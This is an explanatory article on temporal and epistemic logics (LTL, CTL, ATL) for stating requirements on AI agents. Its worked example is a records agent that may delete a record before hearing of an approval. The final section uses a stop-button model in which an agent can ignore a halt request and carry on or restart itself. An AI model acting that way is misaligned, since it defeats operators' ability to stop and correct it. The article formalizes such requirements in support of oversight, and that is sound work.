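# Temporal and Epistemic Logics for Specifying What AI Agents Do, Know and Believe

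## What is an agent's history, and when is a formula true of it?

Temporal logics are formal languages for stating how a system must or may change over time. Epistemic logics do the same for what an agent knows or believes, and hybrid logics add names for particular states of the system. Computer scientists use all three to write specifications, which are exact requirements that an algorithm can check against a description of the agent. To express "the agent never deletes a record without approval" as a formula, they must decide three things that the English leaves unclear: whether an approval counts if it exists but has not reached the agent, whether last week's approval covers today's deletion, and whether the requirement concerns every way events could go or only the way they went.

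Whoever designs or audits an agent uses the formulas to describe it. In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on distributed artificial intelligence, Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish two uses of logic. An agent can reason in a logic, or a designer can use one to state and verify properties of the agent's behavior. The second use works even if the agent cannot reason.

Temporal logic began in philosophy. Arthur Prior was worried about free will and divine foreknowledge, and he took from ancient and medieval logic the idea that a proposition such as "Socrates is sitting down" can be true at one time and false at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior* (1996) describes how he turned "it will be the case that" and "it has been the case that" into operators placed in front of such propositions. He first presented the system in Wellington on 27 August 1954, according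 to Øhrstrøm's *Highlights in the Development of Tense-Logic* (2023). Prior pictured time as a line until 1958, when Saul Kripke, then a high-school student, suggested that an open future has the shape of a tree, in a letter quoted in Vardi's *From Church and Prior to PSL* (2008). Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding book of epistemic logic, analyzed knowledge as truth in every situation compatible with what the agent knows. Astarte's *Tense & temporality* reports that in 1967 Prior saw a use for discrete time in "the working of a digital computer", but the idea took hold in computing only a decade later. Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) adapted a tense logic to programs that are not supposed to halt, such as operating systems. Correctness for these programs, which include an agent that handles requests all day, can't be defined as giving the right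 output at the end.

### The records agent

Researchers usually describe an agent as a Kripke structure, which is a graph of states and transitions in which each state is labelled with the set of atoms true there. An atom is a basic proposition, such as "record deleted", from which larger formulas are built. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, writes the structure as a triple of a set of states, a transition relation R that links each state to its possible successors, and a valuation V that gives the set of states where each atom is true. Logicians also call this structure a model, a sense unrelated to language models.

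An invented records agent, which handles deletion requests, is enough to illustrate most of the ideas here. When a request comes in, a supervisor decides on it privately, and the decision reaches the agent one step later if the agent waits.

| State | Situation | Atoms true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | idle | idle | s1, s2 |
| s1 | requested and privately approved | req, ok | s3, s5 |
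| s2 | requested and privately refused | req | s4 |
| s3 | approval delivered | ok, told | s5 |
| s4 | refusal delivered | ref | s0 |
| s5 | record deleted | del | s0 |

There are eight transitions. The atom ok means that an unused approval exists. It is false again at s5 because the deletion uses up the approval.

The agent sees every atom except ok. At s1 and s2 it sees the same thing, a request, so it cannot tell the two states apart. In either state it may wait or attempt the deletion at once. A gate lets an attempt through only if approval exists. An attempt at s1 therefore leads to s5, while the gate blocks an attempt at s2 and the agent ends up at s4 with a refusal, as it would if it had waited.

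In the transition s1→s5, the supervisor has approved the deletion, but the agent goes ahead without having heard of the approval. A "careful" variant of the agent has the other seven transitions but not this one, so it deletes only from s3, after the approval has arrived.

The model has no atom for an attempt, and at s2 a blocked attempt and waiting are the same step to the same state. No formula over these six atoms can therefore forbid the agent from making an attempt at s2. To forbid it, we would have to split s4 in two and add an atom for a blocked attempt. The choice of atoms limits what any later specification can express, whichever logic is chosen.

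### Paths, histories and traces

A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the transitions. Every state of the records agent has at least one successor, so a path can always continue. Jamroga notes that authors usually assume every state has a successor; without this assumption, a finite sequence that ends in a state with no successor also counts as a path.

A history is a finite initial part of a path and represents what has happened so far. In the history s0 s1 s5, a request came in, the supervisor approved it, and the agent deleted the record without waiting to hear the decision. Replacing each state with its labels gives the trace idle, then req and ok together, then del.

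The six labels are all different, so an auditor who sees complete labels can work out the states from the trace. The agent cannot see ok, so the histories s0 s1 and s0 s2 both appear to it as idle followed by req, and it finds them indistinguishable. One step later it can tell them apart, because it sees told or del if the supervisor had approved and ref if not. Epistemic logic defines its knowledge operator using this indistinguishability relation between histories.

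All the histories that start at s0 form a tree in which each history is a node and its one-step extensions are its children. There are two histories of one step, three of two steps, nine of six steps and 73 of twelve, and the number keeps growing although the graph has only six states. Jamroga calls the graph the computational structure, and calls the infinite line or tree that unfolds from it the behavioral structure. Algorithms have to work with the finite graph even though requirements concern the infinite structure.

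In the philosophical literature on branching time, "history" often means a complete course of events, past and future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) defines a history as an entire path through the tree. A history in this sense trivially determines whether the agent ever deletes a record, but a history of only what has happened so far often does not. "World" is also ambiguous. Singh, Rao and Georgeff usually use it to mean a single state of affairs, but sometimes a whole possible course of events.

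### When a formula is true

Truth is always truth somewhere in a model, and the simplest place is a state. An atom is true at a state if the state's label contains it. "Not", "and" and "or" work as in ordinary logic. The modal operators □ ("necessarily") and ◇ ("possibly") depend on the states to which R leads:

- □φ is true at a state q if φ is true at every state q′ with q R q′.
- ◇φ is true at q if φ is true at some such q′.

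If R is the transition relation, ◇del means "at some possible next state the record is deleted". It is true at s1 and s3 and false at s2. □del, "at every possible next state the record is deleted", is true at s3 but false at s1, since the agent may wait there and go on to s3. If R instead links the states that an agent cannot tell apart, the same clause for □ gives a logic of knowledge. Because only the relation changes, one formula can combine time and knowledge without new evaluation rules.

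Most requirements reach further than one step. For these, truth is relative to a path and a point on it, with the points numbered from 0. The clauses below follow Vardi for the future operators and add two that look backward:

- An atom is true at point i if the label of the state there contains it.
- Xφ ("at the next step, φ") is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at i if ψ is true at some j ≥ i and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j.
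- Fφ ("eventually φ") is true at i if φ is true at some j ≥ i, and Gφ ("always φ") if φ is true at every j ≥ i.
- Yφ ("at the previous step, φ") is true at i if i > 0 and φ is true at i − 1.
- Oφ ("at some point up to now, φ") is true at i if φ is true at some k ≤ i.

F and G include the present moment, but Prior's F did not. In the semantics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for his tense logic, "it will be the case that φ" is true only if φ is true at some later instant. Computer scientists mostly prefer the inclusive reading, but older papers may use Prior's.

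A point on a path divides it into a history and a continuation. The truth of formulas built from atoms with Y, O and the ordinary connectives depends only on the history. Formulas that use X, F, G or U also depend on the continuation, so a history may or may not settle whether they are true. For example, F del, "eventually the record is deleted", evaluated at point 0, is true after the history s0 s1 s5 whatever comes next, but is not yet settled after s0 s2 s4, because the next request may be approved or refused.

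Many paths can start at the same state, so Jamroga says that a formula of this linear kind holds at a state if it is true at the start of every path from that state. Three formulas, checked at s0, illustrate this rule.

The formula **F del** means "eventually the record is deleted". It is true on a path that begins s0 s1 s3 s5, because del is in the label at point 3. It is false on the path that repeats s0 s2 s4 forever, where the only labels are idle, req and ref. A formula holds at a state only if it is true on every path from that state, so F del does not hold at s0. Its negation does not hold there either, because it is false on the first path, so a specification can fail at a state without its opposite being guaranteed.

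The formula **G(req → F(del ∨ ref))** means "always, if there is a request, then eventually the record is deleted or a refusal is delivered". The atom req is true only at s1 and s2. State s2 leads only to s4, where ref is true. State s1 leads either directly to s5, where del is true, or to s3 and then s5. Every request is therefore followed by a deletion or a refusal within two steps on every path, so the formula holds. Pnueli called this pattern, in which one situation is always followed by another, eventuality. An example is an operating system that grants each request it receives. His other basic pattern, invariance, is a condition that every reachable state meets, for instance that del and ref are never true together.

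**G(req → X ¬del)** means "always, if there is a request, then at the next step the record is not deleted". The history s0 s1 s5 already refutes it. In the careful variant, s1 leads only to s3 and s2 only to s4, and neither label contains del, so the formula holds. The formula therefore distinguishes the two agents, which differ by a single transition, without mentioning what the agent knew. This works because, in this model, every deletion that comes too early comes directly after the request.

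### Two questions to put to a specification

The checks just made by hand are instances of model checking, which means deciding whether a given formula is true in a given model. The problem is older than its name, and Vardi traces it to the logician Alonzo Church, who asked in 1957 whether a given sentence holds in all traces of a given circuit.

Satisfiability is a question about the formula alone, namely whether it is true in any model at all. Suppose three people each contribute one requirement:

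- F del: eventually the record is deleted.
- G ¬told: the agent is never told of an approval.
- G(del → O told): whenever the record is deleted, the agent has been told of an approval at some point up to then.

Any two of these can hold together, but no system, including the records agent, can satisfy all three. A satisfiability test detects this before anyone builds a system. Model checking would show only that the combination fails for the agent being checked, which might lead an engineer to repair the agent when the fault is in the specification.

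How hard the two questions are depends on the logic. Theorists measure the difficulty by how fast the necessary time or memory grows with the size of the input, and five grades matter for temporal and epistemic logics:

- **P**: an algorithm solves the problem in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in the input size.
- **PSPACE**: polynomially much memory is enough, though the running time may be exponential.
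- **EXPSPACE**: exponentially much memory is enough.
- **Non-elementary**: no tower of exponentials of any fixed height bounds the running time. For an input of size 4, towers of height one, two and three give 16, then 65,536, then a number with almost 20,000 digits.
- **Undecidable**: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it may run. The standard example is the halting problem, whether an arbitrary program ever terminates.

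A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. For linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of X and U, model checking and satisfiability are both PSPACE-complete. Vardi compares LTL with first-order logic over traces, which has explicit variables for points in time. The two languages can define exactly the same sets of traces, but satisfiability for the first-order language is non-elementary. The difference arises partly because translating a first-order formula into LTL can make it longer by a non-elementary amount.

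These complexity classes are an unreliable guide to how long a particular problem will take to solve. Jamroga points out that they describe only the hardest inputs and ignore constant factors, and that model checking and satisfiability take different inputs, since model checking needs a model as well as a formula. A PSPACE-complete problem can be easy with six states and a short formula, while a problem in P can be infeasible if the model has more states than any computer could store.

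## What can be required of a single history?

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of one course of events at a time. The grammar is short:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Xφ | φ U φ

A formula is an atom p, "not φ", "φ and ψ", "at the next step φ" (Xφ) or "φ until ψ" (φ U ψ), where φ and ψ are themselves formulas. "Eventually φ" (Fφ) abbreviates true U φ, because "true" places no condition on the steps before φ holds. "Always φ" (Gφ) abbreviates ¬F¬φ, "it is not the case that eventually not φ". X and U are therefore the only temporal operators that need their own truth conditions.

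The formula ¬del U told means "no deletion until the agent hears of an approval". It is true on a path that begins s0 s1 s3 s5, where told becomes true at point 2 and nothing has been deleted before then, and false on one that begins s0 s1 s5. It is also false on the path that repeats s0 s2 s4 forever. The agent never deletes anything there, but U requires told to become true at some point, and it never does. People specifying order rarely want to require this, so they use the weak until, φ W ψ, which abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ Gφ, "φ until ψ, or φ always". Some papers, including *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983), use U for the weak operator.

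Like Y and O, the operators S and H refer to the past. φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at point i if ψ is true at some j ≤ i and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i. Hφ ("always up to now, φ") is ¬O¬φ.

### Six requirements as formulas

| Requirement | Formula | Read out |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate before reading | ¬read W auth | The agent does not read until it authenticates; if it never authenticates, it never reads |
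| No use of a permission after someone revokes it | G(use → (¬revoke S grant)) | Always, if the agent uses the permission, someone has granted it at some point up to now and nobody has revoked it since |
| Every request is eventually answered | G(ask → F answer) | Always, if a request comes in, then eventually the agent answers |
| No conflicting commitments | G ¬(c1 ∧ c2) | Always, it is not the case that the agent holds both commitments |
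| Pay at most once | G(pay → X G ¬pay) | Always, if the agent pays, then from the next step on it never pays |
| Delete only on a live approval | G(del → Y ok) | Always, if the agent deletes a record, an unused approval existed at the previous step |

The authentication rule is an example from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for agents built on language models. It is equivalent to G(read → O auth), "whenever the agent reads, it has authenticated at some point up to now". An agent that authenticates once in January and reads all year satisfies both versions. If sessions expire, the right-hand side has to be ¬expire S auth, "no expiry since the agent authenticated".

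For the revoked permission, the version with S allows use after a new grant and rules out using a permission that nobody ever granted. The more obvious formula is probably G(revoke → G ¬use), "after a revocation, never any use", but it is too strong if people can grant the permission again.

Under the formula for answering requests, one answer discharges every earlier request, so three requests followed by a single answer satisfy it. The formula is therefore weaker than a requirement that each request get its own answer.

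The formula for "at most once" needs the operator X ("next"). *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) lists formulas for common requirements on business processes and gives this one as ¬F(a ∧ F a), "never a and eventually a". Because F includes the present moment, one occurrence of a is enough to make a ∧ F a true, so the formula as printed forbids the action altogether.

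The last formula in the table, G(del → Y ok), holds for the records agent. The atom del is true only at s5, which can be reached only from s1 and s3, and both of those states are labelled ok. Any path that starts at s0 has a step before it reaches s5, so there is always a previous state to check. The formula holds for the careful variant for the same reason. It requires the gate to block any deletion that lacks an approval, but it doesn't require the agent to have heard of the approval.

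To require that, we could write G(del → Y told), "whenever the agent deletes a record, an approval had reached it at the previous step". This fails on s0 s1 s5 and holds of the careful variant. The formula G(del → O told), "whenever the agent deletes a record, an approval has reached it at some point up to now", is too loose. In the history s0 s1 s3 s5 s0 s1 s5, the agent makes its second deletion without waiting to hear of an approval, but the approval for the first deletion still satisfies the formula. We can use S to rule this out without requiring that the approval came exactly one step earlier, by writing G(del → Y(¬del S told)), "whenever the agent deletes a record, it had heard of an approval and had deleted nothing since".

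### What the past operators add

Past operators make LTL more convenient but not more powerful. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) recalls Dov Gabbay's algorithm, which turns any formula with past operators into a future-only formula with the same truth value at point 0. For G(del → Y ok), the result can be as short as ¬del ∧ G(X del → ok), which means "no deletion now, and always, if the agent deletes at the next step, an approval exists now". The first conjunct, ¬del, is easy to forget. The corresponding pattern in the list by De Giacomo and colleagues, which they call chain precedence, lacks it, so a run may open with the action that the pattern restricts.

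The two versions agree only at the start of a path. At point 3, O told depends on points 0 to 3, whereas a future-only formula does not depend on points 0 to 2.

Formulas with past operators can also be exponentially shorter than any future-only equivalent, according to a proof by Nicolas Markey that Lidell and Piterman cite. Past formulas are easy to evaluate as a history grows. The formula φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago, so a program needs to store only one bit per subformula however long the history gets. They therefore suit runtime monitors, which read a trace while the agent is still acting.

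### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes a distinction between "nothing bad happens" and "something good happens" that programmers had been using informally. It treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states.

- P is a **safety** property if every sequence outside P has a finite initial part that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a **liveness** property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in P.

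A finite history can therefore show a safety violation, which nothing later can repair, but never a liveness violation, because the good thing might still happen. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives never holding two conflicting commitments as an example of a safety property for agents, and eventually responding to every high-priority request as an example of a liveness property. Of the six requirements in the table, only the one about answering requests is a liveness property. An auditor who reads a log of idle, then req and ok, then del can conclude that G(del → Y told) has failed, but no log can prove that an agent will never answer a request.

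"Never shows" needs a qualification, because the definition counts any sequence of states as a possible continuation, including sequences that the agent cannot produce. Suppose we remove the transition s0→s1, so that every request is refused. F del, "eventually the agent deletes a record", is then false on every path from s0. We can see this immediately from the graph, but could wait forever without being able to establish it from the log alone.

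Many requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness. For example, ¬read U auth, with the strong until, combines the safety property ¬read W auth ("no reading before authentication") with the liveness property F auth ("eventually the agent authenticates"). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P be any property, and let P′ contain each sequence whose finite initial parts can all be extended to members of P. Then P′ is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every sequence except those that are in P′ but not in P. The sequences in both P′ and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If a finite sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside P′ and are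 therefore in L.

Two safety properties together always make a safety property, but this is not true of liveness properties. For example, "eventually the agent is idle forever" (FG idle) and "again and again the agent is not idle" (GF ¬idle) are both liveness properties, since each is achievable from any history, but no path satisfies both. So each goal on a list can be achievable from any history even when the goals cannot all be achieved together.

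Every safety property definable in LTL can be written as Gα, where α is a condition only on the history so far and G requires it to hold at every moment. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) states this known result. G(del → Y ok) and G(read → O auth) already have this form.

### Deadlines

"Eventually" sets no deadline, and people usually want one. A metric bound adds it. The formula F≤D φ, read "within D steps, φ", is true at point i if φ is true at some point j with i ≤ j ≤ i + D. The records agent satisfies G(req → F≤2(del ∨ ref)), read "always, if there is a request, then within two steps the agent deletes the record or receives a refusal". With a bound of one step the formula fails, because an agent that waits for approval deletes the record two steps after the request.

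The bound turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement, because once D steps have gone by without an answer, the history contains the violation. However, somebody has to pick D, and an answer at step D + 1 then counts as a failure even if nobody minded the delay.

When time is counted in steps, bounds add no expressive power, because they can be unfolded into nested X's. For example, F≤2 φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X(φ ∨ Xφ), which means "φ now, or at the next step, or at the one after". Bounds do make formulas shorter, since a bound of 1,000 takes four digits to write, while unfolding it takes a thousand nested X's.

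Counting steps does not measure time, though, because one step of the records agent might last a moment or a weekend, depending on the supervisor. Real-time requirements need models that record durations and logics that can refer to them. *Real-Time Logics* (Alur and Henzinger, 1990) studies what such logics can express and how complex they are. Some results about steps no longer hold in real time. For example, past operators do add expressive power to metric temporal logic when time is continuous, according to the survey *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008). The models may also lack the necessary timing data. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to test household robots on rules such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off", but it leaves out timed rules because current simulators do not track time accurately enough.

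### When the run ends

Many agents do stop, so their histories are finite. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines LTLf, which has the grammar of LTL but evaluates formulas on finite traces. F and G range over the points from the current one through the last. Xφ is true only if a next point exists and φ is true there, so every formula of the form Xφ is false at the last point.

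Some requirements mean something quite different on a finite trace than on an infinite path. GF check, "again and again, the agent checks in with its supervisor", requires infinitely many check-ins on an infinite path. On a finite trace it requires a check-in at or after every point. Nothing comes after the last point, so the agent must check in there, and that check-in also satisfies the requirement for every earlier point. An agent that works for 10,000 steps on its own and checks in at the final one therefore satisfies the formula. FG check, "eventually the agent checks in at every step from then on", also requires only a check-in at the last point of a finite trace.

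X causes a subtler problem. G(req → X ¬del), "always, if there is a request, then at the next step the agent does not delete the record", holds of the careful agent. If someone switches that agent off right after a request, the finite trace violates the formula, because X ¬del is false when there is no next step. The formula can be repaired as G(req → ¬X del), "always, if there is a request, it is not the case that the agent deletes at the next step", which is equivalent on infinite paths and is not violated by stopping. De Giacomo and colleagues looked for such discrepancies in eighteen standard patterns. They extended each finite trace with an endless "end" label and had a program check whether the formula kept its truth value. One pattern failed because its formula, which was meant to keep two actions from occurring next to each other, also ruled out runs that end with one of them.

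A specification can be consistent over infinite runs but inconsistent over finite ones. Suppose two agents, A and B, pass a task back and forth. The specification requires that A hands over at least once, that each agent's handover is eventually followed by one from the other, and that the two never hand over at the same step. An infinite path can satisfy these requirements, but a finite trace cannot, because its last handover would need another after it.

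On a finite trace, every formula is either true or false at the end, and a request still open when the run stops counts as a violation. This is right for a completed task. Dantas and colleagues adopt LTLf for agents' plans because a plan is a finite sequence of actions. But if the trace is one day's log of an agent that will continue working the next day, treating an open request as a violation is wrong, because the request may still be answered.

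### The exact reach of LTL

First-order logic over traces relates points in time by "earlier than" and has the quantifiers "for every point" and "for some point". The rule about revoked permissions becomes "for every point x where the agent uses the permission, there is a point y, no later than x, where someone granted it, and no one revoked it after y and up to x". Writing out the truth conditions of any LTL formula translates it into this logic. Hans Kamp proved the converse in his 1968 doctoral thesis. As *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) states it, every first-order formula with one free variable, which stands for the present moment, has an equivalent built from "until" and "since", whether the points are the natural numbers or the real numbers.

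Rabinovich's proof reduces every first-order formula to a combination of statements of one form: there are points x0 < x1 < … < xn, with a given condition true at each of them and another given condition true throughout each gap between neighbors. LTL can express such a statement directly with nested untils and sinces. The hard part of the proof is showing that the negation of such a statement is also a combination of statements of this form. Gabbay, Amir Pnueli, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi showed in 1980 that the future operators are enough if we judge formulas only at the start of a trace.

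Because of this result, LTL came to be called "expressively complete", a name Wolper thought ill-chosen because LTL cannot express some simple requirements. Suppose, for example, that an agent must check for a stop signal at every second step (points 0, 2, 4 and so on) and may or may not check at the others. One obvious formula, check ∧ G(check → X ¬check) ∧ G(¬check → X check), is too strict. It requires the agent to check now and then alternate between checking and not checking, so it rules out an agent that checks at every step, even though that agent does more than the requirement demands.

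No other formula works either. Wolper proves this with paths on which the agent checks at the first i points, skips point i, and checks at every point after that. He shows by induction on the structure of formulas that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all such paths with i greater than n. Each X moves the evaluation forward by only one point, and "always" and "until" cannot distinguish a long run of checks from one that is a step longer. But the requirement fails if i is even and holds if i is odd, so no formula can express it.

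A finite automaton can check this requirement. It has finitely many states, reads a trace one label at a time, and changes state according to what it reads. Two states, "even" and "odd", keep track of the position, and a third records a violation. An engineer can instead track position in the model itself by adding an atom tick, true at every even point, and writing G(tick → check), "always, at a tick, the agent checks". For the records agent this doubles the graph to twelve states, because a refused request takes three steps and brings the agent back to s0 at an odd point. Another option is to extend the logic. Wolper added an operator for every pattern that a simple kind of grammar can generate, and De Giacomo and Vardi put regular expressions inside the temporal operators. In both cases satisfiability stays PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

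Finite automata also cannot check requirements that need unbounded counting, such as "at no time has the agent paid out more refunds than its supervisor has authorized", where authorizations may pile up without limit. Suppose an automaton with n states could check this. There are n + 1 histories consisting of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n authorizations, so two of them, with i and j authorizations and i < j, must leave the automaton in the same state. If j refunds are then added to both, the automaton must accept both histories or reject both, although the refunds are legitimate after j authorizations and not after i. LTL cannot express this requirement either, since every LTL formula has a corresponding automaton. *The logic of temporal domination* (2023) extends LTL with an operator that can express properties no finite automaton can check.

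A cap on outstanding authorizations removes the difficulty. If the cap is ten, eleven states can represent the count, from zero to ten, and one more records a violation. The records agent has a cap of one, because ok is either true or false and a deletion uses it up. Without a cap, the program that pays the refunds can keep a counter and supply an atom covered, meaning "refunds do not exceed authorizations". The requirement is then G covered, "covered is always true", but a model that includes the counter has infinitely many states.

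## How do you require that something stays possible, or that someone can bring it about?

People who run the records agent may not mind how often it is idle, as long as it can always be brought back to idle. The formula GF idle, "again and again the agent is idle", is too strong because it requires every path to keep returning to s0. Suppose we add a transition s4→s4, which lets the agent stay in s4 after a refusal. On the path s0 s2 s4 s4 s4 …, the agent is never idle again, so GF idle fails, but the agent can still return to s0 from every state on that path.

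No LTL formula expresses the weaker requirement. Suppose some formula φ did. The model with the added transition meets the requirement, so φ would be true on all its paths from s0. Now remove the transition s4→s0, so that an agent that reaches s4 stays there forever. Removing a transition creates no new paths, so φ is still true on every path that remains. But the requirement now fails, so φ does not express it. The argument relies only on the fact that LTL formulas are evaluated on one path at a time, so it also applies to finite automata and any other test of single paths.

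Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives another example of such a requirement, that it is possible to recover from any fault.

### Quantifying over paths

Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a quantifier over paths directly in front of every temporal operator. E means "on some path from here" and A means "on every path from here". The grammar is:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | EXφ | EGφ | E(φ U φ)

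The other combinations are abbreviations. EFφ is E(true U φ), AGφ is ¬EF¬φ, and AFφ is ¬EG¬φ. Every CTL formula is true or false at a state, without reference to a particular path. The requirement about returning to idle is **AG EF idle**, which means that an idle state is reachable from every reachable state. The formula holds with the added transition s4→s4 but fails once s4→s0 is removed.

A tool for LTL can still test a single possibility. EF del, "on some path the record is eventually deleted", is true at s0 exactly when G ¬del does not hold there, so an engineer can check G ¬del and, if it fails, conclude that deletion is possible. This method does not work for AG EF idle, which requires the possibility to exist at every reachable state.

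CTL, in turn, cannot express some properties that LTL can. Suppose an agent is online and may at some point go offline for a single update, after which it stays online forever. It has three states, u (online, before the update), v (offline) and w (online, after the update), with transitions u→u, u→v, v→w and w→w. The LTL formula FG online, "eventually the agent is online forever", is true on every path from u, because a path either stays at u or ends up at w. The closest CTL formula is AF AG online, "on every path, the agent eventually reaches a state from which it is always online, whatever path it takes". This is false at u, because on the path that stays at u forever, the agent could still go offline at any point, so it never reaches such a state. No other CTL formula is equivalent to FG online either. *Model-Checking* (Kfoury, 2018) states this result and its converse, that no LTL formula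 can express AG EF properties.

CTL* contains both logics. It has state formulas φ, which are true at states, and path formulas γ, which are true on paths:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Eγ

γ ::= φ | ¬γ | γ ∧ γ | Xγ | γ U γ

The formula Aγ abbreviates ¬E¬γ. Checking an LTL formula γ at a state means checking the CTL* formula Aγ there. CTL* can also express fairness assumptions, which exclude paths on which someone neglects an option forever. Kfoury lists fairness assumptions among the things CTL cannot express. For the records agent, F del fails at s0, but A(GF ok → F del) holds. The second formula means that on every path, if approvals keep coming, the record is eventually deleted.

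The modal mu-calculus can express more with fewer operators. It has EX and two operators that define a set of states by an equation. μZ.φ(Z) is the smallest set Z for which Z = φ(Z), and νZ.φ(Z) is the largest. Z must stand under an even number of negations, which guarantees that both sets exist. EF idle becomes μZ.(idle ∨ EX Z). For the records agent, the computation starts with the empty set and adds s0, where idle is true. It then adds s4 and s5, which have a step into the set, and in the next round s1, s2 and s3. AG EF idle nests one operator in the other, and *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005) writes it as νX.((μY. idle ∨ EX Y) ∧ AX X), with p in place of idle. The calculus can also require a check for a stop signal at every second step, which LTL cannot express. The formula is νZ.(check ∧ AX AX Z), or "check now, and the same again two steps later on every path". Every CTL*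 formula can be translated into the mu-calculus, but the result is hard to read, and Jamroga compares the calculus to an assembly language.

### From possibility to power

At s0, both EF del and EG ¬del are true, so the records agent might eventually delete a record or might never delete one. This doesn't establish that the agent chooses which happens. Jamroga makes this point with the requirement that a voter can vote and can refrain from voting. In CTL* we can state that both are possible, but not that the voter decides between them.

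To state who can bring something about, we need a model that records who chooses what. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines such a model, called a concurrent game model. It has a finite set of players and a finite set of labelled states. At each state, every player has at least one move, and a transition function gives the next state for each combination of moves, one per player. A Kripke structure is the special case with a single player.

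The records agent example becomes a game with two players. The supervisor chooses at s0 whether to approve or refuse the next request, and the agent chooses at s1 and s2 whether to wait or attempt the deletion. Neither player has a choice at the other states.

A player's strategy specifies one available move after every history. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ is true at a state if the members of the group C can each choose a strategy so that φ is always true on every path that can result when they all follow their strategies. The clauses for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩U are analogous. The operator ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means the same as A, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means the same as E when C contains all players.

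Some formulas evaluated at s0 show how power is divided:

- **⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩G ¬del**, "the supervisor can ensure that the record is never deleted", is true. The strategy is to refuse every request, and the only resulting path repeats s0 s2 s4.
- **⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F del**, "the agent can ensure that the record is eventually deleted", is false, because that same path can result whatever the agent does.
- **⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩F del**, "the supervisor can ensure that the record is eventually deleted", is true, because both of the agent's moves at s1 lead to a deletion.

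The last result may be unwelcome. The agent has no move for declining a deletion that the supervisor has approved, so a designer who wants it to be able to decline has to add one. Without that move, the agent controls only when the deletion happens. At s1, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X del and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X ¬del are both true.

Even if an agent cannot ensure some harm, the others may be unable to prevent it. Alur and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose one of two moves at the same time, and p is true at the next state exactly if the moves match. Neither player can ensure p, and neither can ensure ¬p. When only one player has a choice at each state, as in the records agent example, either one side can ensure the result or the other can prevent it. When agents act simultaneously, "the agents cannot force a leak" and "the overseers can prevent a leak" are separate requirements, and the second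 is usually more useful.

In ATL, exactly one temporal operator follows each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. ATL* allows any combination, as in ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩(F del ∧ F ref), which means "the supervisor can ensure that eventually the record is deleted and eventually a refusal is delivered". The supervisor has to approve one request and refuse another, which requires different moves on different visits to s0. A strategy that depends only on the current state can't do this. For ATL, however, Jamroga proves that whatever a group can ensure by using the whole history, it can also ensure by using the current state alone.

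### Can an operator always halt the agent?

An example agent is either running or halted. While it runs, the operator can press a stop button or leave it alone, and the agent can comply or carry on. Once halted, it stays halted. The table gives the state that follows "running" under two designs of the button.

| Operator | Agent | Button sends a request | Button cuts the power |
|---|---|---|---|
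| press | comply | halted | halted |
| press | carry on | running | halted |
| leave | either | running | running |

In CTL, "an operator can always halt the agent" becomes **AG EF halted**, "from every reachable state, some path leads to a state where the agent is halted". This is true whether the button cuts the power or sends the agent a request. In ATL, the requirement becomes **AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted**, "at every reachable state, the operator can ensure that the agent is eventually halted". This is true only if the button cuts the power. If it sends a request, the agent can carry on forever, whatever the operator does.

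Both designs have the same graph, in which "running" leads to itself and to "halted", and "halted" leads only to itself, so no CTL or CTL* formula can distinguish them. Alur and colleagues call the two readings collaborative and adversarial possibility, and they found the weaker, collaborative one in real verification work. Engineers checking a shared-memory protocol had required in CTL that a processor can always eventually read and write. This guarantees access only if all the other processors cooperate, whereas the corresponding ATL formula guarantees it whatever they do.

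The ATL formula requires only that the agent halt "eventually", so it still allows a halt that takes a million steps, and it doesn't prevent the agent from restarting itself afterwards. A stricter version is AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G halted, "at every reachable state, the operator can ensure that, from the next step on, they can keep the agent halted". The operator can still restart the agent, because ATL lets a player choose a new strategy at each nested ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩.

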